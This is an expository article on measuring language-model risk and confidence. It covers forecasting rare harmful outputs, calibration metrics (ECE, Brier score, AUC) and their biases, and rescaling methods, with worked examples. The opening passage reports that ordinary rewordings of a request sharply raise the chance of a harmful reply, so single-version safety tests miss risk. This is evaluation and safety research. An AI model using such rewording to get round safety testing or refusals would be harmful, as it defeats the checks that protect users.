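Small changes in the wording of a request can greatly change the probability of a harmful reply. For one request, Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 had a 5 in a trillion probability of replying harmfully. For the riskiest of 25 ordinary rewordings, the estimate was 1.5 in a thousand, about 300 million times higher. Estimates as small as the first are uncertain, but harmful replies did appear sooner in samples from the riskiest rewordings. A test set with only one version of each request may therefore miss most of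 the risk.

Even when test queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries, a test set can be too small to include the dangerous ones. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a prompt that appears once in a hundred million queries. A test of a million queries would probably not contain it, but a deployment of ten billion would contain it about a hundred times. If the other queries carry no information about how the model responds to that prompt, no forecasting method can predict the response from them.

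This problem gets worse when the test queries differ in kind from those in real use. When Schwarzer and Niekum took the test queries in the password experiment only from the mildest type of attack, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They also proved that two sets of queries can be almost identical by standard measures of overall difference but differ greatly in their riskiest queries. Showing that test queries resemble real usage on average is therefore not enough to show that the forecast is safe to use.

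Other methods estimate the probability of rare events directly rather than by extrapolation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes estimates for individual events that could serve as inputs to the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that searches for severe behaviour while estimating its probability under a specified distribution of prompts, without access to the model's internals. It notes that OpenAI's simulations of deployment lose precision when events are rare enough. Direct estimation needs no assumption about the tail's shape, but it still requires specifying which prompts users will send. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately producing many severe failures during a test may itself be dangerous.

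Their own solution is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. In the first attempt on real toxic prompts, the highest probability of an offensive first word fell by 47 to 83 orders of magnitude, depending on the model's size. But the trained models had stopped working, and most of the replies the researchers checked consisted of asterisks. A safeguard meant to preserve normal behaviour did not detect this because it monitored the token that opens the model's reasoning, not the first token of its reply. After the researchers moved the safeguard and limited how much training could change the model, the squared error fell by a factor of 3.2 and the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

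## Calibration error and the other scores for confidence

Forecasts of rare outputs are useful only if the estimated probabilities match real frequencies. The same is true of a model's confidence in ordinary answers, so answers given with 90% confidence should be right about 90% of the time. The confidence may be a token probability, a number the model writes, or the share of repeated attempts that agree, and the usual scores apply to all three. Developers rarely publish these scores. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviews the reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and finds that they cover dozens of benchmarks but give no calibration results.

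### A property of a set of answers

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Calibration is defined over many answers, because any one answer is either right or wrong. A single wrong answer with a confidence of 0.8 is no evidence of poor calibration, since a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on about 20 of every 100 answers at that confidence.

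Calibration also depends on the questions, so a claim that a model is well calibrated has to specify them. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) had eight models rate texts on qualities such as politeness. GPT-5-mini's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.077 for offensiveness but 0.780 for hate speech. On *MSQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions from many languages and cultures, most models were right only 20–50% of the time when their stated confidence was above 90%.

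### Four scores and three models

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 70 right. Model A gives a confidence of 0.70 every time. Model B gives 0.95 on 50 questions and gets all of them right, then gives 0.45 on the other 50 and gets 20 right.

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, so a perfectly calibrated model's points all lie on the diagonal. Points above the diagonal indicate underconfidence, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Model A has a single point on the diagonal, at (0.70, 0.70). Model B has one point slightly above it, at (0.95, 1.00), and one slightly below, at (0.45, 0.40). The diagram does not show how many answers each point represents.

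Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. The evaluator sorts the answers into groups by confidence, usually 10 or 15 bins of equal width, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_k / N) · |a_k − c_k|

Here N is the number of answers, n_k the number in group k, a_k the share of them that are right, and c_k their average confidence. Model A has an ECE of 0. Model B has a gap of 0.05 in both groups, so its ECE is 0.05.

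RMS calibration error squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

RMS = √( Σ (n_k / N) · (a_k − c_k)² )

Model B's RMS error is also 0.05, because its two gaps are equal. A model with a gap of 0.50 on 10 answers and no gap on the other 90 would have the same ECE of 0.05 but an RMS error of 0.16.

Neither score shows the direction of the gaps. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) therefore also reports average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident model. This difference is 0 for Model B because its two groups are off by the same amount in opposite directions.

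The Brier score needs no groups. It compares each confidence c_i with the outcome y_i, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) · Σ (c_i − y_i)²

For Model A, each right answer adds 0.09 and each wrong one 0.49, so the average is 0.21. For Model B, the 50 confident answers add 0.0025 each, the 20 other right answers 0.3025 each and the 30 wrong ones 0.2025 each, for an average of 0.1225.

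The AUC of confidence is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model A's answers all have the same confidence, so its AUC is 0.50. Model B's 70 right and 30 wrong answers form 2,100 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 1,500 of them and the other 600 are ties, so the AUC is (1,500 + 300) / 2,100, or about 0.86.

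A third model, Model C, gives the same answers as Model B but with inflated confidence, 0.99 instead of 0.95 and 0.85 instead of 0.45. AUC does not detect this inflation.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| RMS calibration error | 0 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.1225 | 0.221 |
| AUC of confidence | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Model A has the best ECE, but its confidence doesn't help a user choose which answers to trust. Suppose checking an answer costs $1 and accepting a wrong one costs $5. Checking is then worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 20%, so a user who takes the numbers at face value checks every answer with a confidence below 0.8. With Model A, the user checks all 100 answers, which costs $100. With Model B, the user checks the 50 doubtful ones, which costs $50. With Model C, the user checks nothing and accepts 30 wrong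 answers, which costs $150.

The models rank in the same order by Brier score as by these costs, but this agreement depends on the prices. If a wrong answer cost 10, the user would check every answer with confidence below 0.9, including Model C's doubtful answers, and Model C would cost no more than Model B.

Researchers disagree about how useful AUC is. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, treats it as the main score because it shows whether a system can use confidence to decide when to hand a question to a person. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider it less useful in deployment because it ignores the confidence values themselves. A good ranking is enough for users with labelled examples, who can choose a cut-off that works, as with logit margins. Users who have to rely on the confidence values as stated also need calibration.

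### How the Brier score combines calibration and refinement

The Brier score favours Model B because it takes account of both properties. Take a group of answers that all have confidence c, of which a share a is right. Right answers add (1 − c)² each and wrong ones c², so the group's average is

a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = c² − 2ac + a

Adding and subtracting a² turns this into

(c − a)² + a(1 − a)

Averaging over all groups gives the form in *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021):

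Brier = Σ (n_k / N) · (c_k − a_k)² + Σ (n_k / N) · a_k(1 − a_k)

The first sum is the calibration part, which is the square of the RMS calibration error. The second is the refinement part, which is zero if the answers in each group are all right or all wrong, and largest if half the answers in every group are right. The split is exact when all the answers in a group have the same confidence.

For Model A, the calibration part is 0 and the refinement part is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. For Model B, the calibration part is 0.05² = 0.0025. Its confident group adds nothing to the refinement part and its doubtful group adds half of 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.12, so the two parts total 0.1225. Model C sorts its answers into the same groups as Model B, so its refinement part is also 0.12, but its calibration part is 0.101.

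The split comes from weather forecasting. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) credits the two-part version to Sanders, and *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits a three-part version to Murphy (1973). Murphy's version divides refinement further:

refinement = ā(1 − ā) − Σ (n_k / N) · (a_k − ā)²

where ā is the overall accuracy. The first term, uncertainty, is the Brier score of a model that always gives its average accuracy as its confidence. It is 0.21 for all three models. The second, resolution, measures how far accuracy differs between groups, and is 0 for Model A and 0.09 for the other two. A useful forecast should have a Brier score below its uncertainty. Model C fails this test despite its AUC of 0.86, because its miscalibration (0.101) outweighs its resolution (0.09). The names vary between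 papers. According to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), authors have also called the calibration part validity or reliability, and the refinement part sharpness or even resolution.

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended this split to every strictly proper score, for forecasts with any finite number of outcomes. A score is strictly proper if a forecaster can expect the best result only by giving the true probabilities. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, a confidence of 0.70 has an expected Brier score of 0.21, while 0.90 has a worse expected score of 0.25.

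ECE is not a proper score. As *JUCAL* (2026) and *CALIBER* (2026) warn, a model can get a near-perfect ECE by giving its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, as Model A does, without indicating which answers are likely to be wrong.

The Brier score's weakness is that it depends heavily on accuracy. If a model always gives its average accuracy as its confidence, its Brier score is 0.21 at 70% accuracy but 0.01 at 99%. A lower Brier score may therefore mean only that a model is more accurate, which is the confound with capability that *Safetywashing* describes.

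### Bins and small samples

A model may give hundreds of different confidence values, with too few answers at each to estimate accuracy. Evaluators therefore group answers with similar confidence into bins, and the choice of bins affects the result. If an evaluator put all of Model B's answers in one bin, the average confidence and the accuracy would both be 0.70 and the ECE would be 0. Splitting the answers at 0.5 gives the correct ECE of 0.05.

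In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel out. In the worst case, the binned error is 0 when the true error is at least 0.49. They also measured an image classifier's RMS calibration error as about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as high.

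With limited data, chance has the opposite effect and tends to raise ECE. Model A's ECE of exactly 0 was partly luck. If each answer had a 70% chance of being right, only about one test in twelve would produce exactly 70 right answers, and the average ECE over many tests would be about 0.04. Using more bins raises the average further. If a perfectly calibrated model's confidences varied slightly around 0.70 and the evaluator sorted 100 answers into ten bins of ten, the average ECE would be about 0.11, although the true error is 0.

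Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, demonstrated this by simulating a million tests of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 200 answers in 15 bins. The measured error was consistently well above zero. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models, so small tests make well-calibrated models look worse calibrated than they are. The number of bins that gave the least bias grew with the sample size, but it also depended on the model's true calibration, which the evaluator doesn't know.

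### Better estimates of calibration error

The simplest improvement is to put the same number of answers in each bin instead of making the bins equally wide. If most confidences are near 1, equal-width bins leave only a few answers in the lower bins, where chance produces large gaps between confidence and accuracy. Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of answers gave less biased estimates for every binned method they tested.

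A debiased estimator subtracts the gap that chance alone would be expected to produce. For the squared RMS error, Kumar and colleagues use a correction from meteorology:

corrected squared gap = (a_k − c_k)² − a_k(1 − a_k) / (n_k − 1)

Suppose a bin has ten answers with a confidence of 0.80, and seven are right. The squared gap is 0.01 and the correction is 0.21 / 9, or 0.023. Subtracting the correction gives −0.013. A negative value means that the gap is smaller than chance alone would typically produce. With B bins, the number of answers needed for a given accuracy is roughly proportional to B for the ordinary estimate and proportional to √B for the corrected one.

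ECE has no equally simple correction because it uses absolute gaps. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes Kumar and colleagues' approximation, which draws random accuracies around the observed accuracy in each bin, estimates how much this noise adds to the ECE, and subtracts that amount. Neither correction reveals errors that cancel out within a bin.

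Smoothed estimators avoid fixed bin edges. For each answer, a kernel estimator computes the accuracy of answers with similar confidence, giving more weight to the closest. The evaluator has to choose how quickly the weights fall as the difference in confidence grows, rather than how many bins to use.

Two other methods let the data determine the bins. One, from Roelofs and colleagues, keeps adding bins until accuracy no longer rises from each bin to the next. When they used it to choose between three ways of correcting a model's confidence, it picked the best one for seven of ten image classifiers, compared with three for standard ECE. It was also the least biased method for poorly calibrated models, while the debiased estimator was better for perfectly calibrated ones.

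The other method, isotonic regression, finds the non-decreasing step function of confidence that best fits the outcomes. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, uses it to estimate all three parts of the Brier score without having to choose bin settings.

Both methods assume that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. That is reasonable for most classifiers, but GPT-5.4-mini's ratings in Laubrock's pilot study did not fit this assumption. An evaluator should therefore check the reliability diagram before relying on either method.

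Calibration error measured on a small test set is uncertain, whichever estimator is used. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives an interval for the RMS error, which helps show whether a difference between two models could be due to chance.

### Errors that a good average hides

A very accurate model can get a low ECE just by always giving a confidence near 1. If it is right 99% of the time and its confidence is always exactly 1, its ECE is 0.01 and its AUC is 0.50.

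Ferdous found a similar pattern in Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that answered multiple-choice questions about photographs of food. On clear photographs it was 99% accurate. Its stated confidence and the confidence computed from its token probabilities looked alike on the reliability diagram, but their AUCs were 0.49 and 0.92. These AUCs depend on a single wrong answer, because there were only about 100 questions. The evidence is better for photographs with severely reduced resolution, where the model got about eight answers wrong and the AUCs were 0.50 and 0.95.

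An overall average can also hide errors in subgroups. Suppose 50 of Model A's questions are about law and 50 are about medicine, and it gets 45 of the law questions and 25 of the medical questions right. Its confidence of 0.70 is 0.20 too low for law and 0.20 too high for medicine. Its ECE is still 0, which would mislead a user who asks only medical questions.

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes two scores for this problem. Partitioned calibration error measures calibration within subgroups. Proximity-informed ECE groups answers by confidence and by how close each input is to other data, because errors on typical and unusual inputs may otherwise cancel out. Both scores leave fewer answers in each group, which brings back the problem of small samples. They also can't detect errors in a subgroup that nobody has defined.

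Gaps at high confidence often matter most because people are least likely to check those answers. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports the gap at each confidence level for models that filled in missing steps of proofs. For almost all of them, the gaps were largest at the two highest levels. Exceptions at the highest level included GPT-5.2, with a gap of 0.008, and Claude 4.5 Opus, with 0.05. Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, so it is sensitive to large gaps at high confidence, but a single bin with few answers can determine its value.

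### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Guo and colleagues compared an early 5-layer image network with a later 110-layer one. The later network was more accurate, but its confidence was much too high. They suggest that once a large network gets nearly all its training examples right, it can lower its training loss further only by becoming more confident. Developers can often reduce calibration error without retraining the model.

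The remedy they recommend is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number T before the softmax:

confidence = largest value of softmax(z / T)

Temperature scaling is the same operation as changing the temperature when generating text, but the developer chooses the temperature, T, that maximises the log-likelihood of the right answers on a separate set of labelled questions. A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it.

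*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that temperature scaling keeps the ranking of predictions, so it cannot lower accuracy. It keeps the ranking of the options within one question, but it can change the ranking of different questions by confidence. Suppose the top option leads a single serious rival by 0.5 logits on one question, and leads three rivals by 1.5 logits each on another. The confidences are 0.62 and 0.60. With T at 0.5 they become 0.73 and 0.87, so the second answer now has the higher confidence. Temperature scaling can therefore change the AUC of confidence when there are more than two options.

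Platt scaling has two adjustable numbers and works on one score at a time:

new confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·z + b)))

Here z can be a logit or the log-odds of the original confidence. Temperature scaling with two options is the special case where a = 1/T and b = 0. The extra number b shifts every score up or down, much as a threshold correction does for logit margins.

That matters for Model C, whose doubtful answers have a confidence of 0.85 although only 40% are right. Temperature scaling can't bring this confidence below 0.5, because the log-odds of 0.85 are positive and stay positive when divided by T. Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −2.14 lowers it to 0.40, and lowers 0.99 to 0.92. ECE falls from 0.23 to 0.04. The AUC stays at 0.86, because Platt scaling keeps the order of the scores whenever a is positive.

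A correction may also fail on new kinds of input. Ferdous fitted a temperature on clear photographs, where the model's nearly constant confidence of about 0.9 was too low for its accuracy of 99%. The fitted T of 0.5 raised the confidence and cut ECE from 0.090 to 0.002. But on very dark photographs, where accuracy was only 22%, the same correction made the model even more overconfident and raised ECE from 0.650 to 0.756.

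Some corrections also throw away information. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the share of right answers in its bin, so all the answers in a bin get the same value. Resin re-examined an earlier study that had praised a version of this method for its low calibration error. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the method cut the calibration part of the Brier score to a seventh, but the total Brier score more than doubled and accuracy fell from 95.1% to 89.0%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%. The earlier study did not show this damage because it reported neither accuracy nor a proper score. A smoothed form of isotonic regression improved calibration and kept almost all of the accuracy.

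Kumar and colleagues propose a compromise that fits a smooth curve, as Platt scaling does, and then replaces the curve's values in each bin with their average. Because this method has a limited number of outputs, its remaining calibration error can be measured. With 1,000 labelled images and 100 bins per class, its calibration error was 35% lower than that of histogram binning.

### Near-zero calibration error in social-science labelling

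A May 2026 study by Wang and colleagues shows that a near-zero ECE can mean little for a language model. Social scientists increasingly use these models to label large collections of text. The models in the study rated texts from 0 to 100 on 14 qualities, and a rating counted as right if it was close enough to the human one. The researchers then refitted the models' confidence with several methods, using 1,000 labelled examples for each task.

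In one case, DeepSeek-R1-7B rated the quality of arguments, and its confidence was the probability of True relative to False when asked whether its own rating was correct. The results were:

| Method | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Original confidence | 0.665 | 0.637 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.236 | 0.252 |
| Platt scaling | 0.010 | 0.195 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.034 | 0.179 |

Platt scaling almost eliminated the ECE and greatly improved the Brier score. Better calibration alone can account for the entire improvement in the Brier score, so the improvement is not evidence that the model became better at recognising its own mistakes. The ECE was 0.665 before scaling, and RMS calibration error is never smaller than ECE, so the calibration part of the original Brier score was at least 0.665², or 0.442. That leaves at most about 0.195 for refinement, which equals the whole Brier score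 after Platt scaling.

The confidence probably contained little information to begin with. A constant confidence of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25, and temperature scaling came very close to that. If the temperature-scaled confidences were all near 0.5, their ECE of 0.236 implies that about 26% of the ratings were right. A constant confidence of 0.26 would then have a Brier score of 0.19, so the Platt-scaled confidence was about as useful as a constant. Isotonic regression had a slightly better Brier score than Platt scaling, but its ECE was more than three times as high, so an evaluator choosing by ECE would have rejected it.

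Most of the refitting methods pushed the confidences into a narrow range around the average accuracy, which Wang and colleagues call "resolution collapse". They prefer temperature scaling because it preserves the ranking of the confidences, but their figures give little support for this preference. Platt scaling also preserves the ranking if a is positive, and confidences close together can still be in the right order. For GPT-5-mini, averaged over nine datasets, the Brier score was 0.157 after Platt scaling but 0.249 after temperature scaling, again about the same as always giving 0.5. A narrow range may be accurate if the model's confidences don't distinguish its good ratings from its bad ones. The study did not report AUC, which would have measured how well the confidences ranked right ratings above wrong ones before and after each refit.

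The ranking matters because researchers often keep only the labels with high confidence. Wang and colleagues tested this practice on about 4,000 sentences from meetings of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee. They used GPT-5-nano to rate how far each sentence favoured tighter policy, then estimated how strongly the committee's stance followed inflation. The coefficient was 0.0855 with human labels, 0.0477 with all of the model's labels, and 0.0261 with only the model's labels above 90% confidence, so the filter made the estimate worse.

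They attribute this to miscalibration, but a filter depends only on which sentences rank highest. Platt scaling with a positive *a* could change how many sentences pass a 90% cut-off, but those that passed would still be the ones the model originally ranked highest.

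## Token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement between samples

The usual scores apply to confidence from any source, but their meaning depends on the source. A developer with access to the logits can rely on token probabilities that have a low ECE. When the confidence levels a model writes in its answers have a low ECE, users can expect about 90% of the answers marked "90% sure" to be correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can do well on one and badly on the other, and that users normally see only the text.

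### Five sources on one question

Suppose an evaluator asks a model for the capital of Australia and it wrongly answers "Sydney". The most direct measure of the model's confidence is the probability of the answer's tokens, p(answer | question). Say the model gives the bare word "Sydney" a probability of 0.50, "It's Sydney" 0.20 and "The capital is Sydney" 0.10, with the remaining 0.20 on ways of saying Canberra. Its confidence by this measure is 0.50, although it would name Sydney 80% of the time.

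Agreement between samples adds the wordings together. The evaluator draws several replies, groups them by meaning, usually with the help of another language model, and takes the share in the largest group. At a temperature of 1, this share estimates what Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, call semantic confidence:

semantic confidence = the largest P_k, where P_k = Σ p(reply | question) over all replies with meaning k

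In the example it is 0.80. Semantic entropy, which they credit to Farquhar and colleagues (2024), uses the same groups but measures how widely the probability is spread over all of them:

semantic entropy = −Σ P_k log P_k

It is 0 if every reply has the same meaning. In the example it is 0.50, using natural logarithms. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes such a number as uncertainty, not confidence, because it describes the whole set of answers and isn't the probability that any one of them is right. An evaluator can compute its AUC but not its ECE.

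A third source is P(True), from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The evaluator puts the question and the proposed answer into a new prompt, asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and reads the probability the model assigns to (A). This measures how likely the model is to label the answer true when shown it, which can differ from how likely it is to write that answer itself. Stated confidence is a number the model writes in its reply, such as the 95% in "Sydney, 95%".

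The model may also hedge or refuse to answer. To score "I think it's Sydney", an evaluator has to assign a number to "I think". A refusal leaves no answer to grade, so it is left out of the ECE unless the evaluator gives it a score. If a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers the other 60 with a confidence of 0.9, getting 54 right, its ECE on the answered questions is 0. Evaluators should therefore report the share of questions answered alongside the ECE.

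With an invented P(True) of 0.55, the wrong answer would add very different amounts to the Brier score:

| Source | Confidence in Sydney | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the exact text | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| P(True) | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Stated confidence | 0.95 | 0.90 |

### Base models and training on human feedback

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. On a large and varied collection of multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that the biggest models gave to the answer letters were close to the diagonal of the reliability diagram. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples. Good calibration also required showing the model the options before it chose. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse, because even the largest model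 was biased against choosing it.

Without worked examples, P(True) values for a model's own answers were mostly near 0.5 and poorly calibrated. Adding examples mainly improved calibration rather than the AUC. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, especially when the answers were short.

Most chat models are further trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback to produce replies that people rate highly. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested such models and found very poor calibration, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected it on three evaluations. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed a similar loss of calibration. On part of MMLU, the ECE of GPT-4's letter probabilities rose from about 0.007 in the base version to 0.074 after further training.

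The two kinds of training favour different token probabilities. Suppose the training data leave a 70% chance that answer A is right and a 30% chance that B is. A base model minimises its expected loss by giving A a probability of 0.7. If a model is instead rewarded with one point for each right answer, and it answers A with probability p, its expected reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p). This is largest at p = 1, so the best policy is always to answer A, with a token probability of 1 and an accuracy of 70%.

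Calibration can differ a lot between models. On US medical licensing questions, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that 93% of the answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right. For GPT-3.5, only 55% of answers with a similar probability were right.

### Asking the model for a number

If further training distorts token probabilities, the numbers a model writes might be a better source. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested this on five chat models and reported that stated confidence often cut ECE by about half. They describe the comparison as one with the model's conditional probabilities. But most of the models did not provide token probabilities, so they drew ten replies to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the share of the most common answer. The experiment therefore compares stated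 confidence with agreement between samples. The ECEs for two of the models were:

| Model and benchmark | Agreement of ten samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, best of four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4, SciQ (school science) | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |
| Claude 2, TriviaQA | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| Claude 2, SciQ | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
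| Claude 2, TruthfulQA | 0.409 | 0.345 | 0.274 |

In the last column, the model listed four guesses with a probability for each, and the evaluator took the most probable one. Most of the large reductions came from this method. With a single guess, the reduction was usually much smaller, and Claude 2 did slightly worse on SciQ.

Part of the advantage was also only a matter of scale. After temperature scaling, GPT-4's Brier score on TriviaQA was 0.077 with agreement and 0.084 with a single stated guess, so agreement was no worse once its scale was right. On TruthfulQA, agreement still scored 0.362, worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would get. The likely reason is that ten identical answers give a confidence of exactly 1, which no temperature can lower, and TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite the same mistake every time. (The methods can also pick different answers,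 so these Brier scores do not isolate the confidence.)

Tian and colleagues also had the models choose from a list of phrases running from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". They assigned each phrase a probability in two ways, using either a survey of 123 people or how often answers given with that phrase were right on other questions. For GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, ECE was 0.241 with the survey's probabilities and 0.082 with those based on accuracy. People reading the phrases in the ordinary way would have trusted the model too much.

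### What still holds for newer models

The calibration gap between base and chat models has persisted. Nakkiran and colleagues measured semantic confidence on four sets of questions in several model families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but instruction-tuned models and base models that reasoned step by step before answering were not.

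Nakkiran and colleagues argue that base training should already have removed any miscalibration that is easy to correct. If a model were right on only 60% of the questions where its semantic confidence was 70%, it could reduce its loss by lowering the probability of its most likely answer on those questions. But to make that adjustment, the model has to predict which answer it will give before it writes the first word. This is feasible for a short answer but much harder when the answer depends on reasoning the model hasn't written yet. They proved parts of this argument and support the rest with experiments.

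Developers can restore much of a chat model's lost calibration. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a small base model as a reference to correct a chat model's confidence, without labelled answers. With Gemma-3-12B as the reference, GPT-4o's expected calibration error fell from 21.2% to 7.0%.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent comparison of these sources of confidence estimates. Meyer and colleagues put the same 99 TriviaQA questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Their "P(True)" is a number the model writes in a second call, whereas Kadavath and colleagues used a token probability. The agreement score in the 2026 paper is the share of three further replies that match the first.

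| Model | Source | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Stated with the answer | 0.029 | 0.042 | 0.956 |
| DeepSeek Flash | P(True), stated afterwards | 0.133 | 0.132 | 0.920 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Agreement | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Stated with the answer | 0.048 | 0.049 | 0.937 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | P(True), stated afterwards | 0.075 | 0.061 | 0.959 |
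| Claude Sonnet 5 | Agreement | 0.144 | 0.148 | 0.790 |

Stated confidence, here with a single guess, again has less than half the ECE of agreement between samples. DeepSeek's P(True) ranks answers well but is poorly calibrated. Its average was 0.776 when 90.9% of the answers were right, so its Brier score is worse than the 0.083 that a constant confidence of 0.909 would get.

The test was small, and DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight. It also put agreement at some disadvantage, because agreement can take only four values with three samples and was measured by matching text, not meaning. The researchers used the same matching rule for grading, where marking a confident right answer wrong makes the model look overconfident. They checked by hand every answer the rule had marked wrong, and found that four of DeepSeek's 14 apparent errors and three of Sonnet's 12 were correct answers.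 They also dropped one disputed question.

Most models were overconfident on MSQA, so good results on TriviaQA do not carry over to every kind of question. A more capable model does not necessarily judge its own answers better. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026) found in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* that accuracy fell in smaller models and more specialised fields, while the reliability of self-evaluated confidence stayed largely stable. Kadavath and colleagues had found that self-evaluation generally improved with model size, but that finding now looks less secure.

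### Models trained to predict their own accuracy

A developer can also train a model to output a confidence score. Kadavath and colleagues trained a small added output to compute P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. P(IK) was very well calibrated on TriviaQA, the dataset it was trained on, but less so on other tasks. On arithmetic its AUC was 0.928 but its Brier score was 0.194, which fell to 0.042 once the training included arithmetic. On a test of completing the last word of a passage, the AUC was 0.606 and the Brier score 0.431. Training on TriviaQA gave P(IK) some general ability to distinguish questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, but did not make its probabilities accurate on new tasks.

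Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, looked at what such training actually teaches. They took ten small open models and multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic, and defined accuracy on a question as the probability that the model gave to the right option. Before training, the confidence that the models stated had a correlation of 0.04 with this accuracy. The researchers then adapted each model, together with a probe on its last hidden state, to predict the accuracy before answering. On topics left out of the training set, the correlation was 0.73. (The two figures come from different sources, a written number and a probe, so training doesn't necessarily explain the whole gain.)

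They compared the trained confidence with a second quantity, which measures how concentrated the model's answers are:

concentration = 1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy of the option probabilities and M is the number of options. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Its concentration is 0.88. If the favoured option is right, its accuracy is 0.97, and if another option is right, its accuracy is 0.01, but the concentration is the same in both cases.

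On medical questions, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B had a correlation of 0.94 with concentration and 0.81 with accuracy. It was far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option, and it never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from random guessing. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlations were 0.84 with concentration and 0.99 with accuracy. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic followed concentration again when the researchers tested them on science or medicine. Across all test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence followed concentration.

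Yax and colleagues suggest that the models learned two separate things: a general way to estimate how concentrated their own answers are, and a record of how well they do on particular kinds of question. The first appeared early in training and worked on every dataset, while the second appeared later and helped only on similar questions. When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, it still tracked concentration but lost most of its ability to track accuracy. The tests covered only small models that answered without reasoning, and the differences between correlations were often modest because a competent model's concentrated answers are usually right.

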